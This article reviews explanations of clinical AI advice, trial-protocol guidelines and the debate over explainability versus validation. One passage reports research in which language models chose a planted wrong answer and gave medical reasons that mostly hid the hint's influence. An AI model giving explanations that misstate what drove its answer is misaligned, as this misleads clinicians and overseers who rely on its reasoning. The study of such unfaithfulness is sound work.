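# Explanations of clinical AI recommendations: whether trials can plan to audit them, and whether they create unearned trust

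## What explanations of clinical AI advice are and what they are for

Clinical AI systems are programs that estimate a diagnosis, a risk or a suitable treatment for a patient from images, test results, written notes or a mixture of these. Many are neural networks, whose calculations are too long for any clinician to follow. Developers therefore often attach an explanation, meaning anything shown with a recommendation to tell the user why the system gave it. It is unclear whether a clinical trial can state in advance how it will check explanations, or whether clinicians who read them end up trusting the right recommendations.

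### One patient, four explanations

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with fever, cough and breathlessness. An AI system uses her chest X-ray, age, vital signs and blood results to estimate an 82% probability of pneumonia, and it recommends starting antibiotics. The system could explain this recommendation on screen in at least four ways.

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colors the X-ray by how much each area supposedly influenced the output, with the warmest colors where the influence was greatest. Hers is warmest over the lower right lung. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, describes a common technique called Grad-CAM. It works backward from the predicted diagnosis to the network's final convolutional layer to estimate which regions contributed most,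 and produces a coarse map.

A ranked list of factors gives each input a score. For this patient, the list might be: shadow on the X-ray, +28 percentage points; C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), +14; breathing rate, +9; age, +4; normal heart rate, −3. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed computing such scores as Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing credit among players. The computation starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. The order matters because a raised C-reactive protein may change the prediction more after the X-ray shadow has been added. The scores sum exactly to the difference between the average prediction (say 30%) and this patient's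 82%.

A written rationale is a short prose explanation, typically from a language model, such as "Fever, raised inflammation markers and a new shadow in the right lower lobe suggest bacterial pneumonia, so treatment should not wait." A citation is a link to a source, in this case perhaps a guideline passage on antibiotics for pneumonia. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which provides citations by searching a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports and linking its answer to what it retrieves.

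These displays provide different information. The heat map shows which region influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. The ranked list shows how much each input affected the output, but not whether it should have. The citation offers a reason from outside the model to believe the advice, and that reason may be good even if the model would have given the same advice without it. The rationale reads both as a medical argument and as a report of how the model reached its output, and it can be a sound argument while misreporting how the model got there.

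### Fidelity and plausibility

The heat map and the ranked list are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate step produces them after the model has reached its output. Rationales and citations are harder to classify. CORA retrieves its sources before it generates an answer, but Chanda and colleagues point out that the answer may still not reflect them.

The alternative is an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can read its working directly. If a score gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing and age over 65, the clinician can add up the points and doesn't need a heat map. Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one has to be explained with a simpler model that approximates it. Developers have traditionally assumed that readable models are less accurate, but Durak and colleagues describe that assumption as increasingly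 contested. Post hoc methods still dominate in radiology because so many of the tools in use are black boxes. A readable model can still give bad advice if its weights are badly chosen.

An explanation that stands in for the model may not match it. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, while plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician would expect. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) traces the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only fidelity can be evaluated without human judgment. Even the ranked list, which has a theorem behind it, can misrepresent the model. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, and the usual approximations can treat features as independent even when they are related, as fever and inflammation markers are.

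An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Some models that detect a collapsed lung have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, and it is useful because it shows that the model is relying on the wrong feature. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse, because a clinician looking at the screen cannot tell it from a good one.

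Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced that opposite case in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They gave three commercial language models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of the other two almost never did. A reader would therefore have seen medical reasons for an answer that the hint had, in most cases, determined. The researchers detected mentions by matching text patterns, which could miss a subtle acknowledgment, though their manual spot checks agreed with the results. Turpin and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that features a model's explanation never mentions can steer its answer, as recounted in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical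 reasoning in large language models* (2026).

Other tests of fidelity are easier to dispute. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) delete one cited reason at a time from an exam question and see whether the answer changes. In their example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini selects low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. Deleting the jaw and palate leaves the answer unchanged, so the researchers class that reason as cited but unused. But the heart defect remains in the question and points to the same syndrome. A physician who had used every clue would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them, so a reason that fails this test may be redundant rather than made up.

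A more ambitious approach is decoding, which means working out from a model's internal activity which features produced its output. It appeals partly because heat maps have done badly in technical tests. Of the established methods that Durak and colleagues describe, the closest to decoding is testing with concept activation vectors, which examines one concept at a time. Researchers collect images that show the concept, such as lung nodules with spiky margins, and a contrasting set that lacks it. They fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets by the network's internal activity, which gives a direction in that activity for "spiky". Then they measure the share of cases in which a shift in that direction raises the model's score for cancer. The result shows the model's sensitivity to a concept the researchers chose to test, but doesn't fully explain its output for one patient.

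### Four jobs for an explanation

People ask explanations to do at least four things, and the jobs make different demands.

Developers and hospital staff who evaluate a tool before buying it can use explanations to find faults in the model. They can review hundreds of cases together. If the heat maps for collapsed lungs repeatedly highlight chest drains, the model is using the drains as a shortcut instead of detecting the collapse itself. For this purpose, explanations must accurately reflect how the model reaches its output, but they don't need to persuade anyone.

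The emergency physician, by contrast, has one patient and one heat map, and she needs to know whether this particular output is wrong. A highlighted area over the lower right lung fits pneumonia, but it fits an old scar that the model has mistaken for pneumonia just as well. To help her, an explanation has to look different when the advice is wrong, in a way that a busy clinician can notice. Showing that a method exposed a shortcut to developers doesn't show that it can do this.

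Patients may want something different. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a mixed panel of clinicians, other staff, patients, caregivers and students. When panel members said in their own words what transparency required, they most often named where information came from, disclosure that AI was in use and the nature of the data. When they later rated requirements, human review of automated decisions ranked as the most critical, with support from 84% of participants. A short briefing on explanation techniques barely changed their requirements. A list of Shapley scores would meet almost none of them. The panel was self-selected and came from a single hospital, and the study recorded what people said they wanted, not how they behaved when using a system.

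The last use of explanations is to help assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Durak and colleagues note that clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers may share liability, depending on the jurisdiction. A stored copy of the rationale is useful to an inquiry into who should have caught the mistake, even if the rationale misdescribes the model, because it shows what the physician had read when she acted.

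### Validation, trial protocols and three kinds of audit

An explanation can do any of these jobs well without showing that the advice is good. Showing that requires validation, which tests whether recommendations are accurate and whether using them helps patients in the setting of intended use. The setting matters because some mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images performed worse on other vendors' equipment.

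Randomized trials can test whether patients benefit, and every such trial needs a protocol. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline on what protocols should contain, describes a protocol as a document that sets out the trial's rationale, aim, methods, organization and ethical considerations. Funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals use protocols. Pre-specification means fixing the methods, measures and thresholds in the protocol before anyone sees the data.

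Fixing them early helps prevent bias. As Kahan, Forbes and Cro (2020) explain in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking*, investigators who choose an analysis after seeing the data can run several and keep the most favorable, a practice called p-hacking. These choices may look innocuous. According to *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, a review of randomized trials, changing which patients the analysis includes or how it handles missing data can alter the size of the estimated treatment effect.

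Checking explanations would require more choices of this sort, such as how similar two heat maps must be to count as the same, or what share of cited passages must support the advice. There is little established practice to guide these choices. Durak and colleagues cite a count of 490 deep learning studies in radiology from January 2016 to January 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one used a formal measure of its quality.

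"Audit" has three meanings in this field, so it also has to be clear which one is meant. One is an audit of trial conduct, which checks whether staff ran the study as the protocol and the rules require. For the woman with pneumonia, auditors would look for her signed consent form and compare the probability in the trial database with the one on the physician's screen.

An audit of errors, or "performance errors" in trial guidelines, examines where the recommendations fail. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) proposes exploratory analysis of mistakes, separate testing of patient subgroups, and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. It gives users and developers joint responsibility. Such an audit might find that the system misses pneumonia on images from portable X-ray machines. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical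 Devices*, the protocol for a systematic review of trials, defines AI errors as inaccurate outputs of the system. Under this definition, a false rationale for a correct diagnosis counts as an error only if the investigators treat the rationale as an output.

An audit of explanations tests whether they are stable, match the model, and help users tell right advice from wrong. To test stability, an auditor might brighten the X-ray slightly and see if the highlighted region moves. To test the match with the model, the auditor might blank out that region and see if the 82% falls. Testing whether explanations help users requires clinicians and a way to measure what they do.

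### Trust, reliance and the two rates that matter

Trust is what users say or feel about a system, while reliance is whether they follow its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still decide that his advice is the best option available, or trust him in general and reject one suggestion.

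Reliance alone is a poor target because it also rises when users follow bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split it into two rates, which require the user to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Adoption of correct advice (which they call relative AI reliance, or RAIR) is how often clinicians changed to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Resistance to wrong advice (relative self-reliance, or RSR) is how often clinicians kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgment the clinician was relying on. Chanda and colleagues use the same rates for physicians working with CORA.

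In the experiment that introduced the rates, 200 online recruits judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI verdict. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the verdict. Adoption was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without it and 4.40 with it, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in adoption.

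Most of this research, like the work on hotel reviews, is far removed from medicine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used novices.

### An invented example: two hospitals

The two rates can be the same at two hospitals and still lead to opposite results. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 200 cases, and clinicians working alone get 140 right at each. Hospital A's AI is right in 160 cases and hospital B's in 120. Assume that clinicians behave identically at both hospitals and never change their answers when they and the AI are both right or both wrong.

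| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right, unaided | 140 | 140 |
| AI right | 160 | 120 |
| Only the AI right | 48 | 36 |
| Only the clinician right | 28 | 56 |
| **Advice without explanations** | | |
| Corrections adopted | 24 | 18 |
| Right answers abandoned | 6 | 12 |
| Clinicians right at the end | 158 | 146 |
| **Advice with explanations** | | |
| Corrections adopted | 36 | 27 |
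| Right answers abandoned | 14 | 28 |
| Clinicians right at the end | 162 | 139 |

At both hospitals, the explanations make clinicians more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Adoption of correct advice rises from 50% to 75%, and resistance to wrong advice falls from 79% to 50%. At hospital A, this adds four correct answers, because the AI is right when the clinicians are wrong more often than the reverse. At hospital B, it results in seven fewer correct answers, which leaves the clinicians with one fewer than they would have had without the AI.

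At hospital B, the AI is worse than the clinicians, but its advice without explanations still raises the number of cases they get right from 140 to 146, because they accept half of its corrections and reject most of its mistakes. Explanations make them less selective. At these rates, clinicians gain a quarter of the cases where only the AI is right and lose two sevenths of the cases where only the clinician is right, so adding explanations helps only if the first group outnumbers the second by more than eight to seven. That depends on the quality of the advice at that hospital, which has to be established by validation because the explanation can't show it. Real clinicians at hospital B might grow wary after a few bad experiences, which would reduce the loss, but they would first have to find out that the advice was bad.

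Real explanations do not all have the same effects as the invented ones. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting raised adoption but barely changed resistance (71.9% without it, 69.5% with it). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results closer to the hospital pattern. Explanations that included examples raised adoption compared with feature-based ones and lowered resistance compared with no explanation, though the intervals around both effects were very wide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that their effect on whether people followed advice depended on whether the advice was right. A small overall gain of that kind could shrink or reverse with a less accurate AI.

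In this example, an investigator at hospital A who picked an outcome after seeing the data could report that explanations raised the adoption of correct advice by half, and leave out that clinicians abandoned 14 right answers instead of 6. Pre-specifying both rates in the protocol, along with the number of cases behind each, prevents this selective reporting.

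## What trial guidelines ask for: SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI

Investigators usually write a trial protocol with a checklist, so a subject missing from the checklist is easy to leave out of the protocol. For trials of AI systems, the checklist is SPIRIT-AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an extension of SPIRIT 2013, the general guideline on protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out a companion checklist, CONSORT-AI, for the reports that investigators publish after a trial.

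Neither checklist has an item on testing explanations, but both leave room for investigators to plan such a test. How much room depends on the wording of a few items. Both are reporting guidelines, so they cover what authors should describe without prescribing methods.

### How the group chose its items

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI were developed together. In May 2019 the organizers searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, for studies of AI. They found 316 trials, but only 62 had finished and seven had published results. No AI trial in healthcare had a published protocol. The organizers used those seven trials, an earlier review of AI in medical imaging and advice from outside experts to draft 29 candidate items, 26 of which applied to protocols.

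They then ran a Delphi survey, which consults experts in rounds to bring them toward agreement. Of the 169 people they invited, 103 answered the first round and 91 the second. Participants included clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators, journal editors and patients. They rated the importance of each item from 1 to 9 and proposed 12 new ones.

In January 2020, 31 of them met in Birmingham, England, for two days to discuss the resulting 38 protocol items and vote on each one anonymously. An item needed 80% of the vote, so if everyone voted, seven people could keep it out. An item on handling poor-quality input data failed with 73% at first, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it. The final list has 15 items.

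The final list does not show whether anyone proposed an item on auditing, decoding or explaining recommendations, and the main articles give no evidence that the experts considered explanations and voted them down. The articles discuss only one rejected topic, systems that keep learning from new data, which the group left out because healthcare had no tangible examples yet. An item on explanations may have lost a vote, or nobody may have suggested one. It could also have been merged into another item, since the meeting combined two proposals to make the item on outputs and another two to make the item on performance errors. A supplementary table gives the survey scores and votes for every included and excluded item.

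The articles record that participants repeatedly raised safety concerns, because AI systems can make unpredictable errors that people cannot easily detect or explain. For example, an invisible change to a scan may completely alter the diagnosis. The group responded by adding items on earlier validation evidence and the analysis of errors, but it did not require systems to provide explanations.

### The items closest to explanations

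Item 11a(v) reads, in full, "Specify the output of the AI intervention." The accompanying text gives as examples a diagnosis, a probability, a recommended action, an alarm, and an automatic action such as adjusting a drug infusion. Heat maps appear only in the glossary, which lists a class activation map, a kind of heat map, as one form of output. A protocol for the pneumonia tool would therefore have to specify that physicians will see a heat map, but not whether anyone has tested it.

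The glossary defines such a map as a visualization of the pixels that most influenced the predicted class. This definition assumes that the map identifies those pixels correctly, which an audit of explanations would test.

Other kinds of explanation fit the item less well. The glossary defines output data as the system's predicted outcome, and neither a ranked list of factors nor a guideline citation is a predicted outcome. A careful investigator would describe them anyway, because the examples in the accompanying text end with an open category for other outputs.

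Under item 11a(vi), investigators explain how the output will contribute to decisions, what expertise users need to understand it, and what training they will receive. Cruz Rivera and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector that produces a percentage. Investigators should explain in the trial protocol how doctors should interpret the percentage and when to act on it, for instance by removing a lesion if the probability is above 80%.

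Since a heat map counts as an output, the protocol should also specify how physicians should use it. Suppose the pneumonia tool gives a probability of 82% and its map highlights the patient's shoulder most strongly. The physician could reject the advice, look at the X-ray again or ignore the map. If the protocol doesn't cover this, hospitals in the same trial may handle such cases differently. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should disclose any difference between the decision-making planned in the protocol and what actually happened.

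Item 22 comes closest to an audit. Under it, investigators should "specify any plans to identify and analyze performance errors" or explain why they have none. They decide what counts as a performance error, preferably based on earlier evidence. The glossary's examples range from a small drop in accuracy to a wrong prediction or a failure to produce any output.

This freedom means that investigators can already plan an audit of explanations under item 22. For example, three teams writing protocols for the pneumonia tool could all comply with the item in different ways. The first could define an error as a missed pneumonia or a false alarm. The second could also count any heat map that moves substantially after a slight change in the brightness of the X-ray. The third could plan no error analysis and explain that it lacks the staff to review individual cases.

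Investigators can also choose a bad definition of error, one that measures whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is accurate. For example, a team might count a heat map as an error if its warmest area misses the region that radiologists marked as pneumonia. If the model had relied on something else in the image, such as a chest drain, a faithful map would fail this test and a misleading one could pass.

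Core item 23, unchanged from the 2013 list, is the only one of these items that mentions auditing. It covers "frequency and procedures for auditing trial conduct, if any" and whether the process will be independent of the investigators and the sponsor. It does not cover what the model computed, so anyone who searched protocols for the word "audit" would greatly overestimate how many plan to test explanations.

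### Why DECIDE-AI left out interpretability and trust

A later group did discuss explanations and published its reasons for leaving them out. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which applies to small studies, done before a large trial, in which an AI system's advice affects the care of real patients. The project involved 151 experts from 18 countries. A consensus group of 16 chose the final items in June 2021, again with an 80% threshold, so four opponents could block an item if everyone voted.

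Interpretability was one of the topics the experts debated most. The argument for including it was that interpretable outputs could increase trust, help users relate the output to other clinical information, and perhaps satisfy regulators. Some experts replied that an output's clinical value may not depend on whether anyone can interpret it, and that the practical relevance of evaluating interpretability was still open to debate. There was also no generally accepted way to measure interpretability, and the group left the item out.

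DECIDE-AI left out trust for a similar reason: clinical AI had no commonly accepted measure of it. Vasey and colleagues accept that users adjust their trust as they gain experience with a system, and that this trust, whether or not it is appropriate, affects how much the system influences final decisions. They add that consensus methods tend to be conservative, because only widely accepted ideas get enough votes. They attribute the omissions more to a need for research into how to measure interpretability and trust than to a lack of interest.

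The group dropped trust but kept an item on reliance. Under item 12, investigators report how far users agreed with the AI, when and why they did not follow its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. The group also decided that clinicians who use the system are study participants, about whom investigators will collect the kind of data that a test of reliance needs.

However, item 12 does not separate good changes of mind from bad ones. In the invented example of two hospitals, clinicians changed 30 answers without explanations at each hospital. With explanations, they changed 50 at hospital A and 55 at hospital B. Reports of those totals would look similar, even though the explanations helped at hospital A and did harm at hospital B.

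The lack of an accepted measure was a better reason in 2022 than it is now, at least for reliance, because Schemmer and colleagues proposed their two rates in 2023. Fidelity is harder to measure because researchers disagree about what it means when an explanation fails the existing tests.

Other guidance pays little attention to whether clinicians can interpret outputs. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks from searches that ended in September 2024. Seven made recommendations about how people and AI interact. On acceptability to clinicians, the review identifies one framework that mentioned interpretable output in clinical evaluation, a 2020 list of 20 questions about machine learning research. No reporting guideline required expert input from clinicians, who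 would be the obvious judges of whether an explanation is plausible. The review focused on the role of clinicians, so it would not have counted recommendations on explainability unrelated to that role.

Guidelines have also continued to change. SPIRIT was updated in 2025, after SPIRIT-AI appeared. TRIPOD+AI now covers studies of clinical prediction models, and FUTURE-AI is an international consensus guideline on trustworthy and deployable AI in healthcare. The omissions from SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI reflect what their expert groups could agree on by 2020 and 2022 respectively, and later documents may recommend what they left out.

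### What trials report in practice

Investigators comply with the item on errors far less often than with the items on outputs. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) assessed whether 21 protocols adequately reported each AI-specific item in SPIRIT-AI, and whether 19 published trial reports did the same for CONSORT-AI.

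| Information | Protocols that gave it (of 21) | Trial reports that gave it (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the AI | 20 | 15 |
| How the output contributes to decisions | 21 | 14 |
| Version of the algorithm | 11 | 12 |
| Error analysis, or a reason for having none | 5 | 2 |
| Whether and how others can access the AI or its code | 3 | 3 |

Sixteen of the 21 protocols did not meet the item on error analysis, although a sentence explaining why there was none could have met it. Timing explains some of these failures. Zhong and colleagues class seven of the protocols as pre-2021, when SPIRIT-AI was new or did not yet exist. But even if all seven were among the 16, only five of the other 14 met the item. With so few protocols, the compliance rate across all 21 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 47%.

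Poor reporting of access and versions would also make explanations harder to audit. An auditor cannot test a heat map's fidelity without running the model, but only three protocols stated whether outsiders could get access to it. Only about half named the algorithm's version, and test results for one version's heat maps may not apply to the next.

These trials also cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, because no group receives the same advice without one. Eighteen of the 19 trial reports and 17 of the 21 protocols compared the AI system with usual care, and the rest compared it with no treatment or a delayed intervention. These comparisons can show whether the system as a whole helps patients.

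Trials across medicine also report outputs more consistently than errors. Of 65 randomized trials of AI published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared, all stated the output and how it contributed to decisions, but relatively few reported an analysis of errors. These figures overstate how much was reported, because an item that did not apply to a trial counted as met. For some systems, errors are hard to define. A chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy may give subtly bad replies, but during a trial only obvious nonsense can be confirmed as an error. Written rationales for a diagnosis could cause the same difficulty.

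### Should protocols have to cover explanations?

A required item would make investigators state in the protocol how they will test the explanations clinicians see. The main argument for it is that an explanation is part of the intervention. Cruz Rivera and colleagues justify item 11a(vi) by saying that health outcomes may depend critically on how people interact with the AI, and an explanation can change that interaction. Evans and colleagues warn that clinicians may misplace their trust in an inaccurate prediction if its explanation looks satisfactory. If a protocol describes the explanation but includes no test of it, that risk goes unexamined.

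A guideline could cover explanations even though, as the DECIDE-AI group objected, there is no accepted measure for them. SPIRIT-AI covers performance errors without an agreed measure and leaves the definition to investigators. Its developers also wrote 15 items without any published protocols to learn from, because they wanted to improve protocols early.

The objection is stronger where there is no outside standard. Two teams may disagree about how many missed pneumonias are acceptable, but both can check a diagnosis against later tests and the patient's progress. They have no comparable way to establish what a neural network relied on, which is a good reason not to require a test of fidelity. That reason doesn't apply to testing whether clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice, because this depends on the correct diagnosis, which investigators can usually establish.

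Some people doubt that medical AI needs explanations if its recommendations have been validated. Blackman's review of this debate finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. The debate is about whether a system should provide explanations, whereas the proposed item would apply only to trials that already show them to clinicians. A person who considers heat maps useless or misleading has good reason to want them tested before physicians use them.

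The practical objections are harder to answer. Several experts complained that DECIDE-AI already demanded too much for one paper, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to a core list with 33 numbered entries. A required item could also encourage easy tests, since investigators can pre-specify an undemanding one. A team could brighten its X-rays by an imperceptible amount, find that the heat maps hardly changed, and report that its explanations had passed an audit. Readers might then trust the system more without good reason. According to Evans and colleagues, where no guidance on methods exists, reporting guidelines can become a substitute for it, so a vague item might turn a weak test into standard practice.

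A compromise would be to follow item 22 and ask investigators either to state their plan for testing explanations or to say why they have none. Core item 21a of SPIRIT already lets investigators explain why a trial does not need a data monitoring committee. Similarly, Vasey and colleagues say that authors who have not studied how users' performance changes with experience can satisfy the relevant item by saying so and giving a reason.

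For the pneumonia tool, the team might promise to record each physician's diagnosis before and after the advice appears, and to report how often physicians adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice. It might add that it will not test the heat map's fidelity to the model because the manufacturer does not allow access to the model. An ethics committee would then know the scope of the planned checks.

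The response to item 22 suggests that such an item would achieve little by itself, since most of the primary-care protocols neither planned an error analysis nor explained why not. Pressure from journals might help. Only three of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI. The ten trials that reported using it met a median of 96% of its items, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no reporting guideline. However, careful authors may be more likely both to use a checklist and to report their trials fully.

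Editors and ethics committees would also have to judge investigators' reasons. Investigators could fairly say that they did not test the fidelity of a heat map because no accepted measure exists, but that would be a poor reason for not recording how often physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the heat map.

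## The argument that validation matters more than explanation

The DECIDE-AI group left interpretability out of its guideline partly because there was no accepted way to measure it. In 2021, two teams of researchers went further and argued that clinical AI should not have to come with explanations, because current methods do not deliver what people want from them and proper testing does more. Both teams mainly meant post hoc explanations, and several of the best-known replies defend something other than these.

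*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

### What a heat map leaves to the reader

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe three benefits that people expect of explanations: clinicians will trust the system, they will see how it reaches its decisions, and some kinds of bias may shrink. They argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver these benefits at the bedside because the methods fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they see rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals,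 so they argue against making explainability a condition of using a model in practice. Internal validation tests the model on held-back patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

Much of this argument depends on the fact that a heat map marks a region of an image without showing what the model used there. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize the criticism they go on to answer, which is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and so rely on unwarranted intuition. In the pneumonia case, the physician sees a shadow in the highlighted part of the lung and concludes that the model relied on it, as she would have. The map could look the same if the model had relied on a heart monitor's wire crossing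 that spot.

Cinà and colleagues accept this for images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own, but argue that it applies much less to medical records. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, the clinician knows what those are and may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because an explanation such as "C-reactive protein, +14" shows which input mattered but not why. The model may have learned that high values indicate infection, or that doctors order the test when they already suspect one.

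Validation serves some of the three goals better than others. Investigators can look for bias without a heat map by comparing error rates between groups of patients. A good record in a similar hospital is also a better reason to trust a tool than a persuasive picture. But validation only measures how often the model is right and doesn't show how it works.

Ghassemi has also warned that explanations may produce too much trust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk she gave in September 2020, describes research in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but were as likely as non-experts to base their decisions on it. She thinks doctors need to be warned when the model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs. Validation in separate groups of patients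 can supply some of these warnings.

### Ersatz understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on how developers usually produce post hoc explanations. Developers fit a second, simpler algorithm to the black box's predictions instead of to the patients' real diagnoses. The simpler algorithm supplies the explanation, while the black box still makes the predictions. The simpler algorithm cannot copy the black box perfectly, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. Its reasons are therefore not necessarily the reasons behind the prediction, and a clinician who reads them may get a false sense of understanding the model, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding".

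*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which has Ghassemi among its many authors, repeats this step in the argument. It argues that a second model completely faithful to the first would show that the first was never a black box, so the explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

This argument shows that a simple account of a complex model must leave something out, but an incomplete account can still be true. Suppose someone changes the patient's C-reactive protein to a normal value, runs the model again and gets 70% instead of 82%. The statement "With a normal C-reactive protein, the estimate would have been 70%" is then true of the model, although it reveals little about the calculation. Babic and colleagues themselves suggest letting users vary the inputs and see the outputs, as a different way of giving insight into the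 model. They cite evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm are more willing to accept its predictions. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if it doesn't rise as much for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

The paper also objects that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, for reasons that even experts cannot give. It adds that post hoc explanations may confuse people investigating a mistake, because they only approximate the function that produced the mistake. Many systems also chain several black boxes together, so an investigator would have to combine several partial explanations.

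Explanations may also do harm. People tend to fit explanations into a story that matches what they already believe, and a simple rationale can make them overconfident. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* gives an example from IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors use that drug only when it has, and cited a study showing that the drug worked. The study may have been sound, but it didn't justify giving the drug to this patient.

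Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on how a system performs when its intended users operate it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. This is a broader test than internal and external validation of a model, which can be done without a clinician, and it includes any explanations the product displays.

### The comparison with medicines

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, answered the objection that doctors should not act on advice they can't understand by arguing that they already use treatments they can't explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is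 still uncertain. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for that risk.

Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they can reasonably rely on its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on the experts who have examined it.

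The examples do show that a treatment can be worth using before anyone knows why it works. But in those cases other evidence made up for the missing explanation, and AI tools often have less such evidence. Babic and colleagues report that by 2021 most AI devices cleared by the FDA had gone through its 510(k) pathway. There, the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A physician who trusts such a tool as she would an approved drug may wrongly assume that it was tested in clinical trials.

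Drugs are also more stable than AI models. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound as the tablets in the trials. A manufacturer can update an AI model, and even an unchanged model can become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi gave the example of an unchanged model that starts producing wrong predictions during a pandemic. Drugs can also work less well in new groups of patients, but medicine has established systems for collecting reports of side effects. An equivalent system for AI would have to record which version of the model produced the advice, a detail that many of the primary-care trials left out.

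These differences are a reason to validate AI tools repeatedly and locally, not to accept explanations as a substitute. If a new scanner made the pneumonia tool less accurate, its heat maps might still highlight the lungs.

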